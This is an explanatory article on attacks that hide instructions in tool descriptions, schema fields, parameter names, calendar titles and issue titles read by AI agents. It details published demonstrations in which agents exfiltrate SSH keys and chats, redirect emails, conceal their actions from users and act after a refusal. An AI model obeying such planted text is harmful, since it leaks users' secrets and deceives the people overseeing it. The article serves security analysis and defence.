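# Adversarial content hidden in the structural metadata of agent tool interfaces

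## How an agent learns what its tools are

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. It acts through tools, such as a search engine, a calendar, a database or the command line of someone's computer. To use a tool, the model needs its name, a description of it and a list of the inputs it takes, all written as ordinary text. These labels, like filenames and document properties, are structural metadata, which is text that tells software what something is or how to handle it. Conventional programs use this text to sort and route things, but a language model reads it along with the rest of its input. Since 2025, security researchers have published attacks that hide instructions in this metadata.

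### Tool calls

A language model only produces text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how an application turns that text into action. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of one tool and values for its inputs. The application runs the tool's code and sends the output back in another request. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

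The model never runs anything itself, and it normally has no access to the tool's code. It works from the tool definition, which consists of the name, description and schema that the application provides. A schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, with their names, types, defaults and descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the user's request matches the capability in the tool's description. A dishonest description can look exactly like an honest one at that point.

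### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product with a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and OpenAI adopted the following March, replaced those connectors with one message format. In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. The server provides the tools, and can be a program on the user's machine or a remote service. Inside the host, one client per server handles the messages.

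Suppose a user adds a weather server to an assistant. The host starts a client, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The host then passes these to the model. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) describes a workflow in which the model receives the user's raw request together with detailed metadata on the available tools. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the values the model chose, and the result comes back the same way.

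Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, studied twelve agent frameworks, the software libraries that pass tool definitions to a model and carry out its calls. They report that frameworks insert the description into the model's context word for word, and that text in a definition arrives before any user task, whereas text in a tool's response arrives during one. A server can also change its tools later and notify the client, which then fetches the new list.

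The host decides whether a person must approve a tool call. The *Tools* page (2026) of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse one. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) contrasts NextChat, a chat application whose code runs tool calls with no approval step, with ChatMCP, which waits for the user's approval. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), hosts ask for confirmation by default but may also offer an automatic mode, either for every tool or for those the user has picked.

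### One tool definition, field by field

Here is an invented and harmless definition in the current MCP format:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "title": "Weather forecast",
  "description": "Returns the forecast for a city. Use it for questions about weather in the next seven days.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, e.g. Lisbon, Portugal"
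      },
      "days": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 7,
        "default": 3,
        "description": "How many days to return"
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The host, the user and the model all read a tool's `name`. The host needs it to route the call, and can check it against the format the Model Context Protocol recommends, which is at most 128 characters, all of them letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or dots. The user sees it because hosts display the tool's name, parameters and result for each call. The model has to read the name so that it can write it when calling the tool.

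The `title` is for the user, and the model may never receive it. An earlier version of the schema, from Model Context Protocol (2025), reserves it for user interfaces. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists a name, a description, a schema and optional examples as the parts of a tool definition, but no display title. The user can therefore see a different label from the one in the model's context, and the specification's page about tools has no rule linking the two.

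Most of a tool's meaning is in its `description`, which is free prose. A program can check little about it beyond its length. Shaikh and Montaruli note that MCP itself sets no limit on the description's length or content. Some hosts do limit length. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code cuts a description off after 4,096 characters by default, or after 16,384 if the model found the tool through a search. The user may see the description when approving a tool for the first time, but *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, points out that this approval relies on a description that may itself be misleading.

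The model receives each tool's description and is supposed to act on it. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises developers to write at least three or four sentences covering what the tool does, when to use it and when not to. MCP gives server authors similar advice. If a shopping-basket tool deletes baskets after a day, the author should say so in the description so that the model knows before creating one.

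In the `inputSchema`, types, limits and required fields are rules a program can enforce, so a call for 40 days of weather fails validation. The descriptions of `city` and `days` are again prose, which the model uses to fill in the values. Claude Code drops a tool if its schema is malformed or if a top-level property name is too long or contains unusual characters. These checks cover only form, so a parameter description could contain almost any sentence and still pass.

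Sometimes even a rule that a validator could enforce becomes a written request to the model. Anthropic's interface doesn't accept a schema whose top level is a choice between alternative sets of parameters, so Claude Code merges the alternatives and adds a sentence to the tool's description about which parameters belong together.

The last field, `annotations`, contains hints that the host's own code can act on. If a tool is marked with `readOnlyHint`, Claude Code will run a call to it in parallel with other read-only calls, and may repeat the call once if the connection drops. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The same page has no such warning about names, descriptions or schemas, the fields the model relies on most.

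A tool definition can also include other fields, such as display icons and an output schema against which the client should check structured results. The program checks the structure of the data, the model usually reads all the prose in the definition, and the person sees a summary, typically a name and some parameter values.

### What the model has in front of it

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents, write the context available to the model at turn t as

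c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)

where h is the fixed system instruction, p is the user's task, S_t is the set of tool schemas available at that turn, and R_≤t holds every tool response so far. The model M then picks its action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, a_t ~ M(· | c_t).

Suppose the user asks whether to take an umbrella to Lisbon tomorrow. At turn 1, S_1 contains `get_forecast`, R is empty, and the likely action is to call the tool with "Lisbon, Portugal" as the city. At turn 2, R contains the forecast, and the likely action is to answer the user. S has its own index t because the set of tools can change between turns.

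S_t is structure and R_≤t is content, the material the agent works on, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. Conventional software easily keeps the two apart because, for example, it sends a schema to a parser and a weather report to a screen. A language model receives both as text in a single sequence. Any markers that separate them are also text, and the model must have learned to treat them as a boundary.

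Birhan and colleagues call the edge of c_t the model's observation boundary. Some attacks happen entirely outside it. In one of their examples, a malicious server reports success while opening remote access to the machine, and the model cannot detect this. Hidden text in a tool definition is inside the boundary, so a model could in principle notice it and refuse.

S and R overlap somewhat, because filenames and document properties are also structure but arrive inside R_≤t. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool can return a link to a file, with separate fields for the file's address, name, description and type. If the forecast tool returned a link to a PDF, the PDF's name and description would reach the model in the same response as the forecast. The 2025 MCP schema compares such a description to a "hint" to the model.

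The specification recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, but its list of security considerations has no corresponding item for the text of tool definitions.

### Where providers put the definitions

The formula lists h and S_t separately, but in practice the two can end up in the same place. OpenAI converts function definitions into a syntax the model has been trained on and injects them into the system message, where developers also put their standing instructions. The definitions take up space in the context, and OpenAI bills for them as input. Anthropic's interface builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer wrote. In Anthropic's published template, the definitions come before the developer's text.

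Tool definitions sit in the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions. This is unremarkable when the developer wrote the tools, but with MCP the author of a definition may be a stranger. The documentation doesn't establish how much this placement affects whether a model follows the text, which has to be tested.

Both companies now also offer tool search, which saves tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) by withholding most definitions until the model searches for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions in a typical five-server setup take up about 55,000 tokens, and adds that Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50. Anthropic leaves the deferred definitions out of the system prompt and expands each one in the conversation when a search finds it. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes loading them at the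 end of the context. A definition can therefore appear in the middle of a task, close to the tool results.

Even with tool search, the model receives some metadata before it searches. With tool search on, as it is by default, Claude Code loads tool names and each server's general instructions when a session starts. OpenAI's models start with the name and description of each deferred function or, for tools from an MCP server, of the server as a whole. The search also relies on metadata. Anthropic's version searches tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, so the wording of those fields affects which tools the model considers. OpenAI advises developers whose applications load tools from outside the original request to validate the schemas carefully and expose only definitions they trust.

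### Indirect prompt injection and its measurement

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the underlying weakness before MCP existed. *Not what you've signed up for* introduced the term indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or developer plants instructions in material that a model reads. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application retrieves outside text for its model, it "blurs the line between data and instructions". They showed this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. When a user had the chat sidebar open next to a web page, instructions on the page took effect even if the user couldn't see them. They argued that the same could happen through emails that an assistant processes or text that a user copies from a website. They also showed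 that planted text could control whether and how a model called other services.

Nearly all of this came in through R_≤t. Tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs first disclosed in April 2025, is indirect prompt injection in S_t, within a tool's definition. The location matters because a tool description can legitimately give an agent some instructions, since its purpose is to get the model to use the tool in a certain way, while an ordinary web page has no legitimate reason to instruct an agent. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, a tool's description influences the model while it plans, the parameter descriptions while it fills in the values of a call, and the response while it decides what to do with the result.

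The 2023 demonstrations were qualitative. Later studies mostly report an attack success rate, the share of valid trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, by the study's own test of success. For a model M and an attack type i, Birhan and colleagues compute it as

ASR(M, i) = (1 / 5N) · Σ_v Σ_n y(M, i, v, n)

Each attack has five variants v, each variant runs N times, and y is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. In the main benchmark N is 3, so the rate for one model and one attack is computed from 15 trials, and a single trial changes it by almost seven percentage points.

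Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because studies can differ in how they count trials. Birhan and colleagues counted 25 trials as failed attacks even though an error at the model's provider ended them before the agent made any tool call. This lowered the overall rate across 3,375 trials by about half a percentage point, but counting trials this way could have a larger effect in a small study.

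How a study defines success matters much more. Birhan and colleagues used a program to check the logs for signs of success in ten of their attack types, and a language model to judge the outcome in the other fifteen. When they scored six attacks both ways, the rates differed. Shaikh and Montaruli grade their successes by strength of evidence. Of the runs they classed as vulnerable, 64.9% had evidence only that the agent dispatched the attacker's tool call, 23.0% had confirmed contact with the attacker's server, and 12.1% had verified that a secret arrived there. Their success rate would have been about an eighth as high if they had counted only the last group.

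## Demonstrations with poisoned tool descriptions and schema fields

On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs published an attack built around a tool that adds two numbers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), written by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, coined the term tool poisoning and showed the attack working in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can read files, run commands and connect to MCP servers. (Cursor is a host in MCP's own vocabulary, though most security researchers call such applications clients.)

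The tool's code was harmless and only returned the sum of two numbers. But its definition included a third parameter for a free-text note, and its description contained instructions for the model after one accurate sentence. The model was told to read two files on the user's computer before calling the tool, copy their contents into the note, and talk to the user about arithmetic without mentioning the files. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, where people often store the credentials for their other servers. The other was an SSH key, which developers use to log in to remote machines.

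When the user asked for a sum, the agent did all of this. The theft was complete as soon as the call went out, because a tool's arguments go to the server that provides the tool. Cursor passed the description to the model, the model followed it, and Cursor delivered a well-formed call, all without any program malfunctioning.

Beurer-Kellner's own account, *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), adds that the agent explained the extra text to the user as context for personalisation. The two accounts differ on which SSH key the tool description names. In the code on Invariant's page it is the private key, which must stay secret. In the code on Beurer-Kellner's page it is the public key, which can be shared freely, although the surrounding prose describes it as private. Both versions also include the settings file, so credentials were at risk either way.

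### What the user approved

Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but its dialog showed a short form of the tool's name and hid the arguments behind a simplified display. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the entire SSH key. According to Beurer-Kellner, Cursor didn't show the tool's description either, so the user saw what looked like a request to add numbers and couldn't see the instruction or the data it had produced.

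Beurer-Kellner's remedy is "If the model sees it, the user should too." That would have exposed this description, which was long and strange. It would help less against a short, plausible one, and it relies on people reading the definitions of every tool they connect.

A permission dialog covers only the call it is about, even if it shows everything about that call. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, a post from the security company HiddenLayer, Pearcy (2025) describes a test in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat application. Pearcy added an instruction to an addition tool's description for the model to create a file using a different server's tool if the user refused the call. Pearcy refused the call, and Claude created the file without asking for permission.

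### Shadowing: changing how another server's tool works

For its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and the attacker's server provided the addition tool again with a new description. The description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address for forwarding. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent called the trusted email tool but entered the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named. The change appeared in the log only in the arguments of the call.

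Invariant Labs called this shadowing, meaning that a definition from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The addition server in this test had no way to send the email server a message. But the definitions from both servers end up in the same set, S_t, where a sentence about the email tool has much the same standing whichever server it came from. Beurer-Kellner says the attack worked because most hosts join all the descriptions into one prompt, which the model treats as part of its system instructions.

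The attacker's tool never has to run, so the log would contain only one call, to a trusted tool, which the user had asked for.

Three weeks later, Trail of Bits, another security company, published a similar finding in *Jumping the line* (2025). The poisoned description contained an instruction, with a made-up justification, to add an extra step to every command the agent ran on the user's machine. The step would have let anyone else using that machine read and write to the user's home folder. The applications and models the company tried, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while using other servers' tools.

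Trail of Bits draws attention to the order of events. MCP's safety principles require the user's consent before a tool runs, but a description enters the model's context when the host connects to the server, before there is any call to consent to. The post is also doubtful that people would catch the altered command later on. They tend to ask an assistant about things at the edge of their own knowledge, and a developer working in an unfamiliar language may not know which parts of a command are normal. That gives an attacker an advantage even where the dialog shows every character.­

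Harmless tests have shown the same effect. In *MCP*, the security blog Embrace The Red gave a message-of-the-day tool a description that told the model to make a joke in a pirate's voice and then not call the tool. Claude made the joke and didn't call the tool. The blog also used a poisoned tool definition to affect the answer to "What is 1+1?" in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A similar test worked in ChatGPT with a custom action, which doesn't use MCP and describes its tools in OpenAPI, an older format for describing web services. The ChatGPT result suggests that the problem arises wherever an application puts a stranger's tool descriptions into a model's prompt, not only in MCP, where Invariant Labs had announced "a critical vulnerability".

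### Rug pulls and the WhatsApp demonstration

Beurer-Kellner argues that an attack can succeed even if nobody would install a calculator whose description asks for their SSH key, because the description can change after installation. Somebody could publish a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it, and change the description some weeks later. The host fetches definitions from the server afresh, so the new text reaches the model without the user doing anything. This is a rug pull, a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compares it to a known problem with public code libraries such as the Python Package Index, where an author can upload a clean package and later add harmful code. A rug pull in MCP, however, can consist of a few sentences of prose, with no change to the code.

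Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The agent was connected to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server whose only tool offered a random fact of the day. The tool's description looked harmless at installation. The second time the server started, it replaced that description with instructions to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier chats. Some hosts show a tool's description when the user first approves it, but Invariant Labs found that they didn't notify the user when the description changed.

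The user then asked the agent to send a message, and the agent called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the message. Cursor again displayed a confirmation dialog, and this time it contained evidence of the attack. The dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which means little to someone who picks people from a contact list. The visible part of the message was a short greeting. The stolen chats followed on the same line, too far to the right to be seen, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more text.

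WhatsApp's encryption between phones didn't prevent the attack, because the agent had legitimate access to the decrypted messages. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, wouldn't have helped either, because the server only supplied a description. The headline about stealing a message history leaves out that the chats already had to be in the model's context from an earlier request to list them.

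Two days later Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read them when it listed the chats. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and it allows a rough comparison between attacks through message content and attacks through tool descriptions. The text that had worked as a tool description didn't work as a message until the researchers adapted it, and they still found the attack somewhat harder, though it eventually leaked the user's contacts. They suggest that models may give tool output less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because developers train them to rank instructions by source, and that tool output is also less prominent in the context. That would fit with where providers put tool definitions. But the researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and a test of one text rewritten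 for one application can't show whether these explanations are right or the wording just happened to work poorly.

The programmer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, discussed both of Invariant's posts on 9 April in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025). He argued that hosts could address rug pulls by showing users each tool description at the start and warning them if it ever changed. (Pinning, which stores a fingerprint of the approved definition, is a way to automate that warning.) He also wanted hosts to treat the specification's recommendation of human approval as a requirement. He had no remedy for the remaining problems. In his view, the danger comes from giving tools to any model that may also read untrusted text, rather than from MCP itself, and nobody had found a convincing defence after two and a half years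 of work on prompt injection.

### Instructions outside the description

All of these attacks except the last used the description. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), published on 30 May by the security company CyberArk, tested whether checking descriptions more carefully would be enough. Simcha Kosman started from Invariant's addition tool and altered the part of MCP's Python software development kit that generates tool definitions, so that the malicious text appeared in other parts of the schema. The post calls this technique full-schema poisoning. For the first three tests, Kosman recorded the network traffic, which confirmed what the server had sent, and then watched what Cursor did.

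| Where the text was | Result | What the model did | What Cursor's validation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note parameter's type | Failed | Unknown | Rejected the schema as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | Partial | Tried to act on the text | Rejected the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter |
| An extra field that the tool had never declared | Succeeded | Acted on the text | Accepted the definition and the call |
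| The parameter's name, with nothing else altered | Succeeded | Supplied the data that the name described | Accepted the definition and the call |

The failure with the type field is evidence about Cursor, not the model. A type has to be one of a few fixed words, such as "string" or "integer", so a program can easily reject anything else. Kosman points out that the MCP specification doesn't require hosts to be this strict. A more lenient host might have let the text through, but this test didn't include one.

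When the attack text was in the list of required parameters, the model read it and tried to follow it. Cursor stopped the attack only at that point, because the resulting call didn't fit the schema. Kosman counts this as a successful attack on the model, which seems fair, and suspects that some other hosts would have allowed the call. A host could catch such text before the model sees it by checking that every entry in the list matches a parameter the schema declares.

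The undeclared field reached the model because Cursor accepted it and passed it on, even though Cursor did not use it. An ordinary program usually skips unknown fields, but the model read this one with everything else.

The parameter-name case is stranger because it involved no hidden instruction. The description was clean and the schema was correct, but the parameter was named for the contents of the user's private key file, and the agent retrieved them. Models are supposed to infer from a parameter's name what to put in it, so the agent was responding normally to a deceptive name. Checking the schema's form could not reveal the problem, but a person would spot it at once if the host displayed the name.

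HiddenLayer had published a similar result two weeks earlier. Using Claude Desktop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pearcy added parameters to an addition tool and named each after information an attacker might want. The model filled them with the conversation so far, the inputs and outputs of other servers' tools, its own reasoning and its system prompt. Models sometimes invent parameter values, so Pearcy compared the output with other evidence. The reasoning closely resembled what Claude had displayed on screen, and the system prompt was very similar to published versions, with a few differences. The data Pearcy extracted was already in the model's context, whereas Kosman's agent had to open a file first, so the CyberArk test shows that a parameter name can cause an additional action as well as a disclosure.

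Kosman blames two assumptions built into MCP: that a schema with correct syntax is safe, and that a model will reason only about what the schema explicitly documents. The parameter name is good evidence against the first assumption, and the undeclared field is good evidence against the second. But MCP's designers may not have made either assumption. The specification tells hosts to distrust a server's annotations, and Embrace The Red found that it already discusses most of the threats. The assumptions fit Cursor's checks in May 2025 better than they fit the protocol's documentation.

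The post's summary, "No field is safe", also goes further than four tests can support. One of the four fields was safe in the only application Kosman tried, and the post lists default values as a possible entry point without reporting a test of them. Later work sometimes omits these distinctions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists text in the type field as a common example of full-schema poisoning, next to the undeclared field, without mentioning that CyberArk's attempt at it failed. The catalogue includes only threats that someone has demonstrated, but it applies that rule to whole categories, so a category can include an untested variant alongside a tested one.

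### Whether the schema tests add anything

On 8 June a user called Bogdanp (2025) posted *Poison everywhere* to Hacker News. Willison replied that he liked the use of the parameter name, because a careless host could display the innocent description and make the tool look safe. But he didn't think the work added much, because people already knew that any MCP tool they installed could do terrible things, especially alongside a tool that reads their files. He advised people to be careful what they install.

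Several commenters agreed, some impatiently. One said that browser extensions and phone apps had raised the same problem, and that the answer was always to give each program as few permissions as possible. Another noted that the attacks needed a tool for reading local files and suggested not installing one. On the other side, a commenter agreed with Willison that the problem was known but asked how many people would realistically follow his advice. Another pointed out that you can read code you install on your own computer and decide when to update it, but you can't do either with a server someone else runs.

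Willison is right about the attacker. In all of Kosman's schema tests, as in the earlier case of Invariant's addition tool, the victim has connected a malicious server. His point is even stronger for servers that run on the user's own machine, as most did at the time, according to Willison. Unless confined, such a server can open the user's private files itself, without getting a model to do it.

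The argument is weaker when the server is remote or in a sandbox, because the model can then reach things that the attacker's code can't. It is also weaker when the target belongs to another service, as with the email and WhatsApp tools. The advice to "be careful what you install" assumes that people know where to look. Someone who audited the code of Kosman's last tool and read its description would have found only the addition of numbers. On balance, the CyberArk tests show very little about who can attack an agent and more about what an inspection has to cover. This is a modest but practical contribution for anyone writing a scanner or designing an approval dialog.

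### How far the demonstrations generalise

A single success shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works, and none of these posts gives a success rate. Neither Invariant Labs nor Kosman reports how many attempts a test took or which model Cursor was using. Pearcy acknowledges that Claude Desktop didn't always give the same response and that finding names that worked took perseverance. Most of the authors also worked for companies that sell security products, as a commenter on Hacker News complained, and the WhatsApp post advertises Invariant's scanner near the top. This is a reason to expect that the published cases are the ones that worked, though not to doubt the screenshots, and Kosman deserves some credit for including a case that failed.

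Invariant Labs wrote that its attack would work on any host that doesn't properly check or display tool descriptions, and named Anthropic and OpenAI among the affected providers. But its first post on the attack reports experiments only in Cursor.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tried a near copy of the addition tool on seven applications in November 2025. Cursor still read the files and passed on their contents, seven months after the disclosure. Claude Desktop and two coding assistants, Cline and Continue, refused. They rated the other three, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow, "partial", meaning the attack ran but met warnings or limits. They also tried a description that claimed priority over every other server's tools, to make the agent log each of the user's requests. Cursor obeyed this description too, while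 four of the seven applications blocked it.

The study attributes the three refusals of the file-reading attack mainly to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than to any check in the applications. But Claude Code also used Sonnet 4.5 and did worse than Claude Desktop. Either the application makes a difference even when the model is the same, or the model's behaviour varies from run to run, and the study doesn't report enough trials to tell which. Cursor ran on its default setting, which draws on several models, so the study also can't show whether its poor result was due to Cursor or to a weaker model.

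Results have changed considerably with newer models, though unevenly. In July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli measured attack success rates from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model, and found that attacks through structured fields were among the least effective.

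## Case reports on filenames, document properties and labels

Willison's advice to be careful what you install suits attacks through tool definitions, because the victim usually has to connect the attacker's server first. Other structural metadata can reach an agent without that step. Anyone who knows your email address can send you a calendar invitation with a title they chose. Anyone with a free account on GitHub, a site where developers host software projects, can do the same with a bug report to a public project. An agent reads those titles when it lists your meetings or sorts the project's bug reports.

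Titles, filenames and labels help people pick an item out of a list. Writers tend to keep them short, and interfaces show as much as fits, but the underlying software often allows far more text. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) used paragraph-long titles for calendar events, and Google Calendar accepted them. Even a short label can be enough for an attack, because it can send the agent to a longer text somewhere else.

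Programs that pass a label to the model generally copy all of it, because calendars and build scripts treat a title as a string that they should leave unaltered. Most of these labels reach the model in tool responses. In automated build systems, however, a script often pastes the title directly into the model's task, so a stranger's words can end up in the same message as the developer's request.

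### Calendar titles and email subjects that anyone can send

Nassi and colleagues attacked three of Google's Gemini-based assistants: the web application, the phone application and Google Assistant. They sent their own accounts meeting invitations with instructions in the titles and, in a few tests, emails with instructions in the subject lines. An attacker would need the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar would have to add the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They also note that the stricter settings offer little protection from a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who is already a known sender.

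The attack took effect only when the user asked about upcoming meetings and Gemini fetched the events, including the planted title. Depending on the title, Gemini read abuse aloud, recommended an investment or deleted a meeting. In other tests it switched on a boiler, opened the windows of a flat, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. One pair of invitations led it to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server, and an email subject line had a similar effect on the user's mail. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones.

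A calendar event's title could make Gemini open a window, even though Gemini's design should have made this hard. A central model plans the work and hands each task to a specialised agent, such as one for the calendar or one for home appliances. Only the central model can start another agent, and each agent's context stays private. This separation worked as designed, but the central model still read the title because the calendar agent has to report the events it finds. In the appliance tests, the central model acted a turn later, when the user thanked it.

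The user may have had little chance to notice the title beforehand. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, which cites Yair's employer SafeBreach, the calendar hides some events until the user expands the list, but Gemini reads them all.

The paper counts fourteen attack scenarios, which is somewhat generous. Its phishing case extends the investment test, its disinformation scenario relies on someone else's earlier demonstration, and its self-spreading worm is a proposal. Nassi and colleagues also name shared filenames as a channel, but the tests they describe used event titles and email subjects. Their summary of the attacks credits some of the results to a Google document, but the text describes the same tests differently. The remaining demonstrations are still strong, with video recordings of attacks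 on a widely used product, although they can't show how often such a title would work.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and waited while it prepared its defences. In a statement that June, Google listed extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had already used them to turn on a boiler. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of defences they propose would reduce the worst risks from critical to medium. They base this on how much harder an attacker would have to work, not on a retest of Google's fixes.

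### Issue titles that anyone can write

Many software projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when, for example, someone opens an issue (a public bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some maintainers now have an AI agent read each new issue, label it and reply.

*PromptPwnd*, a report by Daelman from the company Aikido Security, describes templates that paste an issue's title and body into the prompt of an agent with tools for running commands or editing the project. Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, followed this pattern. Its template first stored the title and body as environment variables, a standard way to prevent the command line from accidentally executing text. But the model still receives the same text and can follow instructions in it.

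Daelman got the agent to publish test credentials in the text of an issue on a private copy of the Gemini CLI repository. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report. The planted instructions were in the issue's body, which is content rather than metadata, so the test is only indirect evidence that titles are vulnerable. The same template inserted the title and body in the same sentence, and nothing made the title safer than the body.

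Whether strangers can use this channel depends on a setting. By default, the GitHub Actions versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when the person who triggers them has permission to write to the project. Maintainers can turn that restriction off, and may want to if they want automatic replies to bug reports from the public. Daelman found that with Claude Code's restriction off, an attacker could almost always obtain a powerful access token, even if the template didn't include any user text, because Claude could fetch the text with its own tools.

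Cline, an open-source coding agent, had turned the restriction off. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on every new issue. The job included the issue's title in the prompt and let Claude run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan tested the job on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that asked the agent to install a software package before continuing. Claude installed the package in every attempt. Code in the package ran during installation, so Claude could not inspect it first.

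The job had limited permissions, and it directly exposed only one secret, a key for Anthropic's service. Khan worked out what else an intruder could reach from there. Jobs in the same project share a file cache, and Cline's nightly release job reused files from it. An intruder who tampered with the cache could run code in the release job and steal its publishing credentials. Those credentials were nominally for test versions, but they also worked for the normal releases that users installed. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

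Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach someone, and published on 9 February. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction from public GitHub archives, the maintainers merged a fix about half an hour later. They removed the AI job, stopped using the cache in release jobs and began replacing their credentials. But they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry through which Cline distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

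On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of the program, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machines of people who updated. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. Cline's own code in the package was otherwise unchanged. The company described OpenClaw as non-malicious, according to AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, but whoever used the token could have installed almost anything.

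Accounts differ on whether the intruder got in through an issue title. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The AI Incident Database says the actor "reportedly" did so. Khan found failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that suggested cache tampering. Khan called the issue job the most obvious path but wrote that the first step was unclear. According to the archive reconstruction, an account with a name very close to that of GitHub's own automation opened and closed several test issues in late January, just before those failures. The timing makes an issue title the most likely way in, but this evidence is circumstantial, so the case is weak support for the claim that hidden text in a label has led to a real compromise.

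Other products had the same weakness two months later. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports work by Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They put instructions in the title of a pull request to be examined by Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code for vulnerabilities. The agent ran commands, collected credentials and disclosed them in its security findings or in the job's log. The researchers also obtained a secret key from Google's Gemini CLI Action, but that test used comments as well as an issue title, so it doesn't show that the title alone would have been enough.

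Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid the researchers $100. According to Guan, it fixed the problem by forbidding one command, and the attack would still work in principle with different text, though Guan did not attempt a full bypass. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's standing instructions but did not change the agent's tools. Guan argues that this kind of injection is "context that the agent is designed to process" rather than a bug. If that is right, there may be no way to clean a title and keep it useful, and the remedy would be to limit what the agent can do after reading one. Khan and Daelman both recommend this. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read files and perhaps post a reply, but it does not need a general command line.

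### Page addresses, tab titles and form fields

A website's owner chooses its page addresses and titles and can add form fields that visitors never see. A browser tab shows the first few words of a title, while an agent working in the browser can receive the whole title and the page's underlying structure.

In August 2025 Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* described tests of these channels in a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms. The main tests covered 123 cases in 29 scenarios and included attacks in ordinary content, such as a malicious email asking the agent to delete messages. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also built a separate "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, including hidden form fields and text in page addresses and tab titles. On this set, the defences reduced the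 success rate from 35.7% to 0%. All the tests used a mode in which Claude takes most steps without asking the user.

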